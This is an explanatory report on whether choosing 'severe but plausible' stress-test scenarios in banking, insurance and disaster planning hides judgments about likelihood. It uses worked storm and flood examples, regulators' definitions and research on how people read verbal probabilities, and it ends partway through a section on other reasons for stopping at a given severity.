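# Hidden probability judgments in the choice of "plausible" stress scenarios

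## Stress scenarios and the claim that they need no probabilities

In a stress test, an organisation supposes that a bad event, called the stress scenario, has happened and works out the consequences. Central banks run stress tests on commercial banks, and insurers run them on their own books. Engineers do much the same for dams and power stations, and security planners do so for attacks, often under other names.

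Banking has the most formal version of the stress test. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, defines a solvency stress test as an assessment of how "certain developments" affect an institution's capital, made by projecting that capital forward. Better Regulation (2018) reprints the guidelines containing this definition. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any.

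The definition does not include how likely the developments are. People who run stress tests often count this as an advantage, because the probability of a rare disaster is hard to estimate and causes arguments, and a scenario lets them proceed without it. Critics reply that anyone who calls one disaster "plausible" enough to plan for, and a worse one too "remote", has already judged how often such things happen. A small example with every number stated helps show whether the critics are right.

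### One storm, worked two ways

An imaginary insurer covers 10,000 houses on one stretch of coast for $300,000 each, or $3 billion in all. It holds $400 million to pay claims. Its directors are worried about hurricanes.

One way to help them is with a deterministic scenario: one specified sequence of events, or set of values, whose consequences the analyst works out as if it had happened. The analysts pick a storm that comes ashore at the main town with winds of 130 miles an hour. Their engineers reckon that such winds destroy 15% of the value of a house on average. Fifteen percent of $3 billion is $450 million, which is $50 million more than the insurer has, so this storm would ruin it. (That is a complete stress test. A real one mostly adds bookkeeping.)

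The other way is to use a probabilistic model, which covers the whole range of storms and assigns a probability to each. Real models use thousands of simulated events, but this example uses four invented ones and assumes for simplicity that at most one storm strikes in a year.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 8% | $30 million | 10% | 10 years |
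| Moderate | 1.5% | $150 million | 2% | 50 years |
| Severe (130 mph) | 0.4% | $450 million | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Extreme | 0.1% | $900 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The fourth column holds the exceedance probability, the chance that a loss of at least a given size occurs in a stated period, here a year. It is the running total of the second column, starting from the bottom row. A loss of $450 million or more happens in a severe storm (0.4%) or an extreme one (0.1%), so its exceedance probability is 0.5%. People who ask how likely a scenario is usually want this figure, not the chance of an exact outcome such as a storm with winds of 130.0 miles an hour, which is practically nil.

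The return period is the inverse of the annual exceedance probability, so a probability of 0.005 gives a return period of 200 years. If years are independent, a "1 in 200 year" loss has a 14% chance of occurring at least once in the next 30 years and a 37% chance of not occurring in the next 200, although the term is easy to misread as a timetable. A percentile expresses the same probability as the share of years with smaller losses. The insurer loses less than $450 million in 99.5% of years, so that loss is at the 99.5th percentile.

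Severity is how bad the assumed conditions are, here the wind speed and the place of landfall, not how much a particular firm loses. A rival with half as many houses on the same coast faces the same severity and half the loss. Usage varies, however. Analysts at the European Central Bank (ECB) measure a scenario's severity by its position in the tail of a distribution of forecasts, the thin end where the rare outcomes lie, which makes severity itself a statement about probability. It is clearer to keep severity and probability separate, so that 130 miles an hour describes the storm and 1 in 200 describes how often the coast sees losses that bad.

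With the table in hand the insurer can also work out an average. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the standard formula, in which $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $d_i$ the damage it does:

$$E(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, d_i$$

For the four storms this comes to $7.35 million a year, or $735 a house, which is a starting point for the premium. TU Delft points out that the average does not show whether the risk comes from many small events or a few huge ones. Here more than a third of the average loss comes from the two worst storms, which between them strike in one year out of 200. Analysts therefore usually also plot the full curve of exceedance probability against loss.

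Specialists in natural disasters distinguish the two methods in the same way. In *Understanding disaster risk*, a glossary on the United Nations website PreventionWeb, deterministic risk concerns the impact of a single scenario, while probabilistic risk concerns all possible scenarios, with their likelihoods and impacts. The UN's disaster-reduction office, then called UNISDR, noted that the single scenario tends to be a severe historical event or a "worst case". PreventionWeb says elsewhere that "analysing one event does not show how likely it is to occur".

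### Why the answer needs no probability

"What would we lose if X happened?" is a conditional question. The analyst takes X as given, so the answer doesn't depend on how probable X is. Suppose the insurer's meteorologists raise their estimate of the annual probability of a severe storm from 0.4% to 4%. The average annual loss rises from $7.35 million to $23.55 million, but the loss if the severe storm strikes is still $450 million.

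In symbols, with $L$ for the year's loss and $X_i$ for the possible events (including a year with no storm),

$$P(L \ge \ell) = \sum_i P(L \ge \ell \mid X_i)\, P(X_i)$$

A probabilistic model needs the probability $P(X_i)$ of every event $X_i$ and the loss given that event, whereas a stress test can estimate the loss given one $X_i$ without specifying any probabilities.

The calculation leaves out the probability of X but may still use other probabilities. The 15% damage figure is an average over houses, some of which will lose a few tiles and some the whole roof. A bank that asks what a recession would do to its mortgages has to estimate what share of borrowers would default in that recession. These are probabilities given X, and the claim that the exercise is neutral was never meant to cover them.

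The stress tests run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have the same structure at full scale. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a global recession in which US unemployment climbs from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall 30% and share prices fall about 58%. The Federal Reserve feeds this scenario into a set of models, along with the banks' own data on their finances and risks (Federal Reserve, 2026). In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 32 large banks would together lose nearly $708 billion in this recession, and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, compared with a required minimum of 4.5%. People can accept those figures whether they expect such a recession next year or once a century.

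### What "not a forecast" rules out

Official exercises nearly always carry a disclaimer. The Federal Reserve states in its document that "These scenarios are not Federal Reserve forecasts", and it uses the word "hypothetical" throughout. The EBA keeps to the conditional in its *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), reporting that the largest EU banks "would be resilient to a severe hypothetical stress scenario". The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) goes further, describing the scenario as "not a forecast" and "not a set of events that is expected, or likely, to materialise".

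These disclaimers are sensible, because a central bank that published a path to 10% unemployment without one might cause a panic. But a scenario can involve a view of likelihood without being a forecast. The Federal Reserve attaches the same disclaimer to its baseline scenario of moderate growth, which it builds to resemble the average projections of private forecasters. That baseline reflects, at least in part, what people expect. The disclaimer means only that the Federal Reserve is not making the prediction itself.

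The Bank of England's sentence is itself a judgment about likelihood, because calling a set of events not likely puts an upper limit on its probability, even if a vague one. The Bank also calls its scenario a "tail risk" scenario, which places it among the rare outcomes, and "severe but plausible", though "plausible" is harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve likewise describes its projections as involving an outcome "more adverse than expected". Such wording is hard to avoid, because readers need to know roughly what sort of event they are looking at.

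### Three strengths of the neutrality claim

This report uses "the neutrality claim" for the idea that a stress test avoids probability. People can mean quite different things by it, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them.

The weakest version of the claim is that the exercise publishes no probability. The imaginary insurer could make this true by printing its $450 million figure without the "1 in 200", even if its analysts had chosen the storm by looking up the 200-year loss in the table.

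A stronger claim is that nobody used a numerical probability, even in private. Suppose the insurer has no table. Its analysts choose winds of 130 miles an hour because old people in the town remember a storm like that, and they reject 180 because they think a storm that strong will never happen there.

The strongest claim is that the exercise depends on no likelihood judgment. A likelihood judgment is any view about how probable something is, whether a number, a range, a ranking ("a flood is more likely than an earthquake") or a bound ("less than 1 in 1,000"). The analysts who dismissed the 180-mile-an-hour storm as "never going to happen here" made a likelihood judgment, because they put a very low upper bound on its probability.

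The two weaker claims are often true. The Federal Reserve specifies its recession through 28 variables, from unemployment to the dollar's exchange rate against the yen, and none of them is the probability of the recession. A committee can also choose a severity by pointing to a past crisis, without calculating a percentile. Critics of the neutrality claim can accept all this because they dispute the strongest version, and showing that an exercise contains no numerical probabilities does not answer their objection.

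### Choosing, working out, acting

A stress test involves choosing a scenario, working out its consequences, and acting on the result. The conditional question of what would happen if X occurred belongs entirely to the second step. Logically, the answer doesn't depend on how probable X is, but this shows only that the second step can be done without that probability.

In the EU, a different body even chooses the scenario. According to the EBA's set of frequently asked questions, *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) designs the scenarios in collaboration with the ECB, national authorities and the EBA. The ESRB's covering letter, *Adverse scenario for the EBA 2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), dates the General Board's approval of the adverse scenario to 14 January 2025. The banks' losses in that scenario were still unknown. The General Board had to choose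 one adverse scenario from many possible ones, and calculating losses conditional on a scenario could not determine which one to choose.

Two central banks' scenarios show how open that choice is. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 recession, short-term interest rates fall to 0.1%. In the Bank of England's 2025 recession, a global supply shock drives up inflation, and the Bank's own interest rate rises to 8%. These are nearly opposite tests of a bank. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the Federal Reserve's scenario rules out a recession with persistently high rates and so understates how fragile banks are. Probability is one possible reason for preferring one recession to the other, or for stopping at 10% unemployment rather than going on to 20%. Other possible reasons include a known weak spot in the banks' loans or a written rule, such as the Federal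 Reserve's rule for severity. The dispute is over whether those other reasons are enough to settle the whole choice.

Deciding how to act on a stress test can require a probability. The insurer knows that it would be $50 million short. Suppose another company offers to cover that gap for $1 million a year. The cover is a bargain if storms that bad come every 20 years, because it prevents an average loss of $2.5 million a year, but it is a poor buy if they come every 1,000 years, because it then prevents an average loss of only $50,000 a year. The insurer cannot tell from the $450 million figure whether to accept the offer. The economist Jeremy Berkowitz made a similar complaint about banks' stress tests in the late 1990s.

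An organisation can avoid this calculation by adopting a rule in advance, such as "always hold enough to survive the chosen scenario". American bank regulation works much like this. The stress capital buffer is the extra capital that a large bank must hold because of the test. According to the Levy Economics Institute, it equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus four quarters of dividends, or 2.5%, whichever is larger. A bank whose ratio falls by 3 points in the scenario and whose dividends come to half a point must hold a buffer of 3.5%. The Federal Reserve has frozen the current buffers until 2027. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 for reforms that include averaging results over two years and, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026), inviting public comment on the scenarios every year. The Bank of England leaves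 more room for judgment. It treats the test as one input among several and says there is no mechanical link between the result and the capital that a particular bank must hold.

The American formula does not include a probability, so the likelihood of the recession can affect how much capital banks hold under that formula only through the choice of recession. According to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, six trade associations that lobby for banks asked the Federal Reserve to soften its proposed 2026 scenarios. They argued that because the scenario design directly affects binding requirements, it should stick to risks that banks "may plausibly face".

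## What "plausible" and "remote" mean

The trade associations wanted the Federal Reserve to test banks only against risks they "may plausibly face", and the Bank of England calls its scenario "severe but plausible". Neither phrase comes with a number, but each may still contain a judgment about probability, depending on what the speaker means by "plausible". People use the word in at least four ways.

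### Four meanings of "plausible"

Suppose an analyst at the imaginary insurer proposes a storm with 180-mile-an-hour winds, and a colleague replies that it is plausible.

She may mean that it is *likely enough to matter*, so that its probability meets some threshold, $P(X) \ge t$, even if she has never put a figure on $t$. This is purely a judgment about likelihood. The threshold tends to fall as the stakes rise, since a 1 in 1,000 chance deserves attention if the event would ruin the firm but not if it would break a window.

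Or she may mean that the story is *internally coherent*: its parts fit together. A scenario in which the wind flattens the town while the yachts in the harbour ride at anchor undamaged fails this test. Coherence has a connection with probability, but a limited one. For a scenario made of two parts, A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

and coherence concerns only the last factor, which measures how well B fits once A has happened. $P(A)$ can be as small as anyone likes. A contradiction has probability zero, so finding one kills a scenario, but there are any number of perfectly coherent stories about things that will never happen. (Most novels are examples.)

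People also call an event plausible when *a known mechanism produces it*. Meteorologists can explain how warm water feeds a hurricane and what conditions would push its winds to 180 miles an hour. If C stands for those conditions, the explanation supports a fairly high value for $P(X \mid C)$ but doesn't show how often C occurs. Scientists understand fairly well how an asteroid ten kilometres across would devastate the planet, and one about that size hit it 66 million years ago, yet no insurer holds capital against another such impact.

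The least demanding meaning is *not ruled out by what is known*. A colleague who uses the word this way claims only that the probability isn't zero. A scenario passes this test more easily when the person judging it knows less. Someone who knows no meteorology, for example, cannot rule out a hurricane with winds of 400 miles an hour, which a meteorologist could.

A scenario likely enough to matter is also coherent and consistent with what people know, but it may lack a known mechanism. Doctors, for example, may notice a drug's side effect years before anyone can explain it. A scenario can also be coherent, well understood and consistent with everything people know but still be very unlikely, such as a storm that comes once in a million years.

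### What officials mean by the words

*A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), written for the ECB, defines plausibility as the "validity (likelihood)" of an extreme event. The word "likelihood" places this definition under the sense "likely enough to matter". In one of the paper's models, a scenario has low plausibility when the shocks that would produce it are unlikely, and the paper notes that in a stress test the same number can also measure severity. A "severe but plausible" scenario is then one whose likelihood falls between an upper and a lower limit.

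In its guidelines for banks, the EBA defines plausibility as the degree to which a scenario is likely to materialise, and gives several grounds for judging it: consistency with current economic and financial variables, a coherent narrative, and support from probability distributions and past experience. Coherence therefore counts as evidence of likelihood. Psychologists have studied how good that evidence is. *Scenario design and calibration* (2009), a chapter in a textbook on bank stress tests, reports no established measure of plausibility and concludes that the threshold seems to depend on a risk manager's judgment.

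British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of the 95 risks in the National Risk Register. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". An earlier Cabinet Office definition excluded "highly unlikely variations". Both define "plausible" by likelihood. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) instead excludes "extreme or implausible variations", which is circular because it defines the plausible as what remains after removing the implausible. In older internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials asked for a "challenging yet plausible manifestation" of each risk, based on appropriate background information. This puts more emphasis on evidence and mechanism.

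Once officials have settled on the worst plausible version of a risk in the register, they score how likely it is, in bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, these are chances over five years, so the bottom band means less than about 1 in 2,500 a year and the top band more than about 1 in 18. Officials put the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill at 5–25%. The register also includes a total failure of the electricity network, although the UK government describes such a failure as "highly unlikely", the same phrase it uses for what it leaves out.

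The natural way to reconcile these is to read the exclusion as applying within each kind of risk. Officials drop the versions of a power cut that would be highly unlikely even among power cuts, not everything that is highly unlikely overall. They can therefore drop one scenario as implausible and keep another that is much less likely. Suppose serious floods happen in 10% of years, and officials drop a version that only 1 in 100 such floods would match. Its annual probability is 0.1%. Suppose also that a rare industrial accident happens in 0.02% of years, and they keep a version that 1 in 10 such accidents would match. Its annual probability is 0.002%, so the flood they dropped is 50 times as likely as the accident they kept.

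"Remote" is easier to define, at least in American accounting. The PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) reproduces for auditors the standard on losses that may or may not occur, such as damages in a pending lawsuit. The standard classifies these losses by likelihood. A loss is "probable" if the events that would confirm it are likely to occur, "remote" if the chance of them is "slight", and "reasonably possible" if the chance is in between. A company enters a probable loss in its accounts if it can estimate the amount, and discloses a reasonably possible one. It generally doesn't have to disclose a remote one.

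The current rules keep these definitions. They contain no numerical thresholds, as Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* points out. An accountant can therefore call a lawsuit remote without using a number, but still has to judge likelihood.

### How a better story can be a less likely one

If a coherent narrative were good evidence of likelihood, the EBA's mixed definition would do little harm. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that it can point the wrong way. They tested whether people respect the conjunction rule,

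$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

which holds because every case in which A and B both happen is a case in which B happens.

In their best-known experiment, they told 142 students about Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Another group of 88 students had ranked the same descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% of them also put feminist bank teller above bank teller. The students asked about probability seem to have judged how well each description fit Linda instead.

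Two other experiments are closer to stress testing. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students for the chances of various events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

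That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a smaller effect, raising the estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%.

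No one in these two experiments saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. The extra detail may also have been useful, by reminding a student who had forgotten about earthquakes that they can cause floods. That would be a reason to raise the estimate for floods in general, but a flood caused by an earthquake still can't be more likely than a flood from any cause.

Critics of the Linda problem argue that "bank teller", listed next to "bank teller and feminist", may suggest a teller who is not a feminist, and that some people may hear "probable" as something like "believable". To avoid these readings, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist teller as more likely. When they instead asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist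 teller. Fewer social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error (36%). In a different problem about heart attacks, asking for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

The objection makes little difference to the meaning of "plausible", though. If the students did take "probable" to mean "believable", then adding a detail increased believability, even though it cannot have increased probability.

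A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step added to it. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, a five-step story has a 33% chance of happening in full and a ten-step story has an 11% chance. The whole story still looks likely because each step does. Tversky and Kahneman describe an analyst who improves a scenario by adding plausible causes and representative consequences, and a lawyer who fills in a missing motive. They note that such additions "can only lower probability".

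A stress scenario needs a lot of this sort of detail because it has to specify interest rates, house prices and much else. A narrative that ties these together makes the scenario more plausible, in the sense of coherence or known mechanism, but each addition makes that exact sequence less probable. The additions don't change the exceedance probability, which counts every route to a loss at least that large. The flood experiment suggests that readers are bad at distinguishing this probability from the probability of the story, since the students gave a flood by any route a lower chance than a flood by one route.

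### The numbers people attach to the words

Even when people use a word to mean likelihood, they may not convey how likely they think something is. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951, after an American intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. He said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

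Kent's remedy was a fixed scale that matched words to odds. He kept "possible" off the scale because he wanted to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, and for which the evidence supported no odds at all. In this sense, "possible" means "not ruled out by what is known", and Kent thought this was useful to tell a reader who might need a contingency plan. He admitted that people also use "possible" for low odds and "remotely possible" for very low ones, such as those below 5%.

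Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, later asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to assign probabilities to 41 such expressions. Answers ranged from 10% to 80% for "possibly" and from 25% to 95% for "serious possibility". Answers varied less for expressions of low probability. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, and 80% of the analysts came within ten percentage points of it. For "some slight chance", the most common answer was 10%, and 77% of the analysts came within ten points.

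This agreement could hide large differences. Wark offered only multiples of ten, so a respondent who thought "slight" meant 1 in 1,000 would have had to round down to zero, and both zero and 20% count as agreeing with 10%. Two engineers whose estimates differed that much would build very different sea walls. Neither "plausible" nor "remote" was among the 41 expressions, but the accounting standard defines "remote" as a "slight" chance, so the same problem applies to it.

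Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, extended Kent's list and had 326 students mark each expression on a scale from 0 to 100. The students' answers also differed widely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person interpreted such expressions fairly consistently but that interpretations varied widely between people, although other studies have found that the same person's interpretation changes with context, such as how common the event is.

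People also seem to inflate the words for small chances. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies of such words, gives an average reading of 10% for "rare". European drug leaflets reserve that word for side effects in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. David Budescu and colleagues studied how people read the likelihood terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines in an official table of numbers. According to the EU food safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' figures matched the table poorly, the ranges for different terms overlapped a lot, and readers overestimated low probabilities. Giving them the table helped only slightly.

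Another option is to print the numbers inside the sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this format and three others on 924 people, using phrases such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". They took the ranges from the directive that governs wording in American intelligence reports. The same directive gives "remote" as 1–5%. The imaginary insurer's directors take a loss with a probability of 0.5% a year seriously enough to plan for it, although that probability is below the directive's range for "remote".

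### Plausibility as something other than probability

Some theorists have given "plausible" an exact meaning that is not about likelihood. In the 1940s the English economist George Shackle proposed that people facing a one-off decision judge a possible outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened, given what they now know, rather than by its probability. He called this potential surprise. It ranges from zero for something perfectly possible to a maximum for something the person considers impossible.

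Lotfi Zadeh's possibility theory, from 1978, has much the same structure turned upside down. Each event gets a degree of possibility $\Pi$ between 0 (impossible) and 1 (nothing speaks against it). The difference from probability lies in how the degrees combine. If A and B cannot both happen, then

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B), \qquad \Pi(A \text{ or } B) = \max(\Pi(A), \Pi(B))$$

Degrees of possibility, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1, so a new scenario can be added without lowering the degrees given to the others. The insurer's analysts might give the minor and moderate storms a possibility of 1 each, the severe storm 0.7 and the extreme one 0.3. The possibility of a storm that is severe or worse is then 0.7, the larger of 0.7 and 0.3.

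This suits scenarios rather well. If the severe storm is divided into 50 versions by exact landfall location, each has on average a fiftieth of the storm's probability, but each can keep a possibility of 0.7. A detailed scenario can therefore be highly possible even though its probability is close to zero. The theory ranks events by how strongly present knowledge counts against them, which makes it a graded form of "not ruled out by what is known".

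However, it doesn't justify rating a persuasive, detailed story as more plausible than a simpler version of it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in possibility theory, so a feminist bank teller cannot be more possible than a bank teller. Felt surprise does break the rule. In their example, hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set but won the match. Shackle's potential surprise is stricter than the feeling, because in his scheme the longer report has to be at least as surprising as the shorter one.

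Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because small possibilities never add up. Consider a plant with 1,000 independent components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault in a year. The probability of at least one fault is 63%. But if each fault has a possibility of 0.1, the possibility of at least one is still 0.1. Degrees of possibility also don't yield an average loss, so the insurer could not use them to decide whether to buy cover for its $50 million gap.

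An event with a possibility of 1 may be anything from certain to extremely rare. Many theorists, however, read a low possibility as a ceiling on probability, so that a possibility of 0.01 means a probability of at most 1%. Shackle would have rejected this reading because he thought that unique decisions had no frequencies to put a ceiling on. Still, it is hard to see how someone who would be astonished by a storm could also expect one every five years. A committee can call a scenario plausible and mean only that nothing rules it out, but when it sets a worse one aside as remote, it puts a ceiling on that scenario's probability, unless it has some other reason for leaving it out.

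## The argument that choosing a severity is a judgment about frequency

Critics of the neutrality claim argue that choosing how severe to make a stress scenario nearly always means setting worse ones aside as too unlikely. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. However bad a scenario is, someone can nearly always describe a worse one.
2. The designer of a stress test has to stop somewhere.
3. The designer stops there because anything worse is too remote.
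4. "Too remote" is a likelihood judgment.
5. So the choice of severity contains a likelihood judgment.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because designers can have other reasons for stopping. A numerical example shows what the argument implies when all the premises hold.

### What a $20 billion scenario leaves out

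Imagine a government fund that pays for flood damage, and a risk model that gives its managers these figures:

| Loss in a year of at least | Annual probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 10 years |
| $5 billion | 2% | 50 years |
| $20 billion | 0.5% | 200 years |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 2,000 years |

The managers choose a $20 billion flood as their stress scenario, keep $20 billion in reserve to pay for it, and dismiss the $100 billion flood as too remote. They plan for a loss with an annual probability of 0.5% and ignore one with a probability of 0.05%. If they have read the table, their threshold for "too remote" lies somewhere between the two. That is a wide range, but the threshold is still a judgment about likelihood, and taxpayers could reasonably ask the managers to defend it.

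The table also shows how much lies beyond the scenario. Writing $L$ for the year's loss in billions of dollars,

$$P(L \ge 100 \mid L \ge 20) = \frac{0.05\%}{0.5\%} = 10\%$$

so in one out of ten years with a loss of at least $20 billion, the loss is at least $100 billion. The $20 billion flood is the mildest member of the group of disasters it stands for. Suppose for simplicity that floods come only in the four sizes in the table. The largest would leave $80 billion of damage unpaid, which averages out at $40 million a year. Homeowners or taxpayers would bear that cost, even though the fund passes its stress test exactly.

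Insurers face a version of this problem when their capital requirement comes from a model of the 1 in 200 year loss. *Bringing together stress testing and capital models* (2015), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, discusses what managers should conclude if a stress test produces a larger loss than the model does. The model may be wrong, or the scenario may be rarer than 1 in 200. Managers can't tell which without some idea of how likely the scenario is.

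### Why the question is "this bad or worse"

The chance of one exact loss is practically zero, as it was for the insurer's storm, and a loss within a narrow range is not much more likely. If the probabilities in the table follow a power law between $20 billion and $100 billion, the chance of a loss between $20 billion and $20.5 billion is about 1 in 5,800 a year, and the chance of one between $20 billion and $20.01 billion is about 1 in 280,000 a year.

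None of this changes how often the fund runs out of money, because any flood that costs more than $20 billion exhausts its reserve. The managers therefore need the exceedance probability, which stays at 0.5%.

The meaning of "worse" is obvious for a single loss figure but less obvious for a recession scenario like the Federal Reserve's, because a rise in interest rates may hurt one bank and help another.

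### Berkowitz and the statistical purgatory

The argument grew out of a complaint about how banks used stress tests, which Berkowitz, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, made in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999). Banks at the time used models that estimated the probabilities of different trading losses to calculate value at risk, a loss that they should exceed only rarely, such as 1% of the time. They ran stress tests separately and gave the scenarios no probabilities, so managers received two sets of forecasts and had no way to combine them.

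Berkowitz thought this made the stress tests useless for decisions. A scenario might bankrupt the bank but be too unlikely to matter, and the managers could not tell how likely it was. He described stress testing as stuck "in a statistical purgatory", and he had heard that some firms generally ignored their results for this reason. Regulators could reject a test as too mild, but to certify one as sound they would have to agree with the bank on the probabilities of unusual or unheard-of events.

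His remedy was to put the scenarios inside the risk model. Someone chooses a probability $\alpha$ for the stress scenario, and the model assumes normal conditions the rest of the time. The chance of a loss of at least $\ell$ is then

$$P(L \ge \ell) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{normal}}(L \ge \ell) + \alpha\,P_{\text{stress}}(L \ge \ell)$$

Suppose the flood fund's managers estimate from past records alone that the chance of a loss of $20 billion or more is 0.1%. They add a scenario in which a sea wall fails, which always costs at least that much, and judge its annual probability to be 0.4%. The combined probability of such a loss is 0.996 × 0.1% + 0.4%, or almost 0.5%. Berkowitz allowed $\alpha$ to be subjective. He also extended the method to several scenarios, each with its own probability, and let those probabilities change with recent events.

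He expected this to discipline risk managers, because they would have to state their probabilities and could then check the combined forecast against what happened. However, 20 years without a failure would be only weak evidence that the managers had chosen $\alpha$ well. If the sea wall has a 0.4% chance of failing each year, it has a 92% chance of surviving the next 20 years. If the true annual chance of failure is ten times higher, it still has a 44% chance of surviving them.

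Berkowitz complained that stress tests lacked probabilities, which banks needed in order to act. In his last lines he remarks that one would assume stress tests have probabilities at least implicitly attached, but that "it need not be the case under current practice". He did not make the argument in the numbered premises, which is that choosing a scenario, an earlier step, already involves a rough judgment of likelihood.

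### Rebonato's rough probabilities

Riccardo Rebonato, a finance professor who has also worked at the bank RBS and the investment firm PIMCO, spent years looking for a way out of what Berkowitz called the "statistical purgatory" of stress testing. In *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing*, he argues that a stress test is useless unless it helps people answer the question "Should we worry?" He thinks this requires only a probability of the right order of magnitude, enough to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

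The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, concluded after the 2007–09 crisis that estimating the probabilities of stress events in advance was "problematic", because statistical relationships tend to break down under stress. In response, Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, removed the most extreme 3–5% of past market data, used the rest to describe normal times, and relied on subjective probabilities for crises. They placed such judgments in a grey area between quantifiable risks and deep uncertainty, where no probability is defensible.

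Rebonato uses a Bayesian net to keep the subjective probabilities consistent. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability given its immediate causes. The flood fund's net might have only two steps, a major storm surge and the failure of the sea wall. If a major surge has a 2% chance of occurring in a year, and the wall has a 20% chance of failing when one occurs, the chance of both in a year is 2% × 20% = 0.4%. If engineers can only say that the wall's chance of failing in such a surge is between 10% and 40%, the result is between 0.2% and 0.8%, which may be good enough.

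Rebonato argues that people find such conditional probabilities easier to judge. Few of us could give the chance that we will be hit by a car tomorrow, but most could guess that someone hit by a car has a 40–60% chance of ending up in hospital. The chance of ending up in hospital this way still depends on the chance of being hit, however. The method's weak point is that every net needs a probability for the events it starts from, and for rare disasters this is often the hardest one to estimate.

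In later work, Rebonato comes close to the conclusion that Berkowitz rejected. *Why We Need Climate Scenario Probabilities and How to Get Them* (Rebonato, 2024) says that financial scenarios rarely come with explicit probabilities, but that experienced users can tell a pressing danger from one as remote as a falling meteorite. In Rebonato's words, the probabilities are "at least in the back of the users' mind".

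Rebonato thinks climate scenarios are different. A competent portfolio manager has a view on how severe a one-point rise in bond yields is, but probably has none on the relative likelihood of two paths for greenhouse gases over the rest of the century. He says researchers estimating the economic damage have mostly used the most severe of the standard paths, which some scientists consider virtually impossible and others defend. If he is right about the portfolio manager, people can use a severe scenario because it is standard, without having any view of its likelihood.

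Rebonato's own solution starts with limits on what governments will spend. A carbon tax cannot take 100% of national income, and he doubts it would take much more than the 8–10% that the world spends on healthcare. He sets the average expected tax equal to the price of European emission permits, and from the resulting distribution he derives probabilities for temperatures in 2100. A second version, which draws on economists' opinions, gives a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C of warming. The two versions give similar average warming, at 2.80°C and 2.75°C. Rebonato finds this agreement reassuring, but some of it arises because he shifts the economists' figures down towards what governments actually charge for carbon.

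### Other reasons for stopping

The argument holds only if designers stop at a given severity because they think worse scenarios are too unlikely. Suppose a hydrologist convinces the flood fund's managers that $100 billion floods come every 20 years, not every 2,000. If they would still keep their scenario at $20 billion, their original choice did not depend on the larger flood being rare.

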